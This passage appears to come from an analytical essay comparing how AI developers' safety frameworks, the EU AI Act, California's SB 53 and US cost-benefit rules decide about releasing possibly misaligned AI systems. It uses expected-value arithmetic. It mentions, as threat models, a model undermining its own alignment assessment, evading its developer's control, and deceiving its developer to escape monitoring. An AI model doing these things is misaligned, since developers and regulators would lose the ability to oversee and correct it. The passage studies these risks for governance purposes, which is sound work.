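The new policy distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk, which is what one company's systems add to the danger from everyone else's. With the values in the developer's table, an argument from marginal risk can favor release even when a rival is very unlikely to release a similar system. If p were 60%, S would have an expected value of −4, so the developer should withhold the system. But suppose there is a chance r that a rival releases an equivalent system with ordinary safeguards if, and only if, the developer holds back.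 The expected value of withholding is then −5,960r, so S is better whenever r is above about one in 1,500.

A company can therefore justify releasing a system by citing a very small probability that the release will restrain someone else. The policy partly guards against this. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve.

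METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check by reviewing the 2025 pilot and parts of both 2026 reports. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this rating. The finding concerns Anthropic's argument and does not imply that the risk was high.

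Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process. They expect different terms in future.

The form of Anthropic's case has changed more than its conclusion. In the pilot, the company described what its models could and would do, then went through the possible pathways one at a time. The February report kept the pathways but rested on four general claims about the model, including that it could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The August version expressed the whole argument as a sum of products, which makes it easier to see which claim an objection affects but also makes the case look more like a calculation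 than it is.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety frameworks on what a model can do, and neither framework gives a probability for misalignment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards at each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 adds levels for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

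This is close to stipulation, as in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers usually add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, which corresponds to choosing S over D. A developer can follow this rule without settling on a value for p, but gives up about 20 units if the optimistic adviser turns out to be right.

The knowledge condition can be very weak. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A company that acts for this reason is following a precautionary principle, and it doesn't need to estimate how likely the capability is. But OpenAI delayed the release rather than permanently banning it, so it gave up much less than it would have under strict maximin.

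OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's use of marginal risk, this makes the level of danger OpenAI accepts depend on what the least careful company does.

It is hard to predict from such frameworks what a company would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them against the risk management practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the field is new, but vague commitments also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

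### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, but the Act does not require this. A regulator could treat a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units as worse than a certain loss of 100, although the expected loss is 100 in both cases.

Some of the Act's duties apply before anyone has estimated a probability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks that could spread widely through society. The amount of computation roughly indicates what a model can do but not what its goals are, so this trigger works like the companies' capability thresholds.

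The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do this in words, as in one of the code's examples, a matrix in which a risk is "unlikely" and its impact "high".

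Such a label can cover probabilities that call for different choices. If "unlikely" means anything from 0.1% to 5%, the expected value of D runs from about 90 to −405, while that of S stays between 73 and 80. By expected value, the developer should choose D at 0.1% and S at 5%.

Signatories must also define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, uncertain safeguards and improvements in the model after the assessment. A developer with poor evidence therefore has to stay further below its limit than one with good evidence. This resembles maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by the worst estimate consistent with the evidence. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But each company proposes its own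 limit, so two developers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One possible cause is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

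The law's damage condition is exact, but its knowledge condition sets no minimum probability. Lawyers could argue that the optimistic adviser's one in a million is not a material risk and that the pessimist's one in five is. The law's damage threshold is also far lower than Anthropic's. The company reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the law's definition in separate documents. A risk that Anthropic rates "low" in its Risk Report could therefore be higher under California's definition, which also covers many smaller disasters.

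California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They must also report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could comply using expected value, maximin or a capability threshold if it disclosed its approach and kept to it.

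### Cost-benefit analysis in American agencies

American federal agencies have the most explicit rule. Since 1993, an executive order has required them to regulate only when the benefits justify the costs, and detailed guidance explains how to calculate both. The Biden administration revised that guidance in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025.

Cost-benefit analysis suits risks with good records, such as car accidents. If an agency cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it may leave the benefit of preventing it out of the total, which amounts to treating the probability as zero. Critics of the method see this as a reason to use precaution instead, but Phillips-Robins wants agencies to keep the method and make better estimates.

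The 2003 guidance offers a compromise for agencies that can't quantify an important benefit. They can calculate how large the benefit would have to be for a regulation to break even. Suppose a regulation requiring heavy safeguards costs $2 billion and would help prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the probability of that disaster by one in 5,000. If the disaster is human extinction and the agency accepts Posner's minimum cost of $600 trillion, a reduction of one in 300,000 is enough.

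The agency must also decide how much to discount future losses. The 2003 guidance normally uses annual rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. A loss of $10 trillion in thirty years counts as $1.3 trillion today at 7%, $4.1 trillion at 3% and $5.5 trillion at 2%. The choice of rate changes the break-even probability by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the disagreement over the probability of misalignment.

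Suppose both of the developer's advisers think that a misaligned system has a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster, and that the rule would eliminate that danger. The rule then lowers the probability of disaster by one in ten million on the optimist's estimate, so it fails even at Posner's figure. On the pessimist's estimate, the reduction is one in 50, and the rule passes easily, even for the $10 trillion disaster at the 7% rate.
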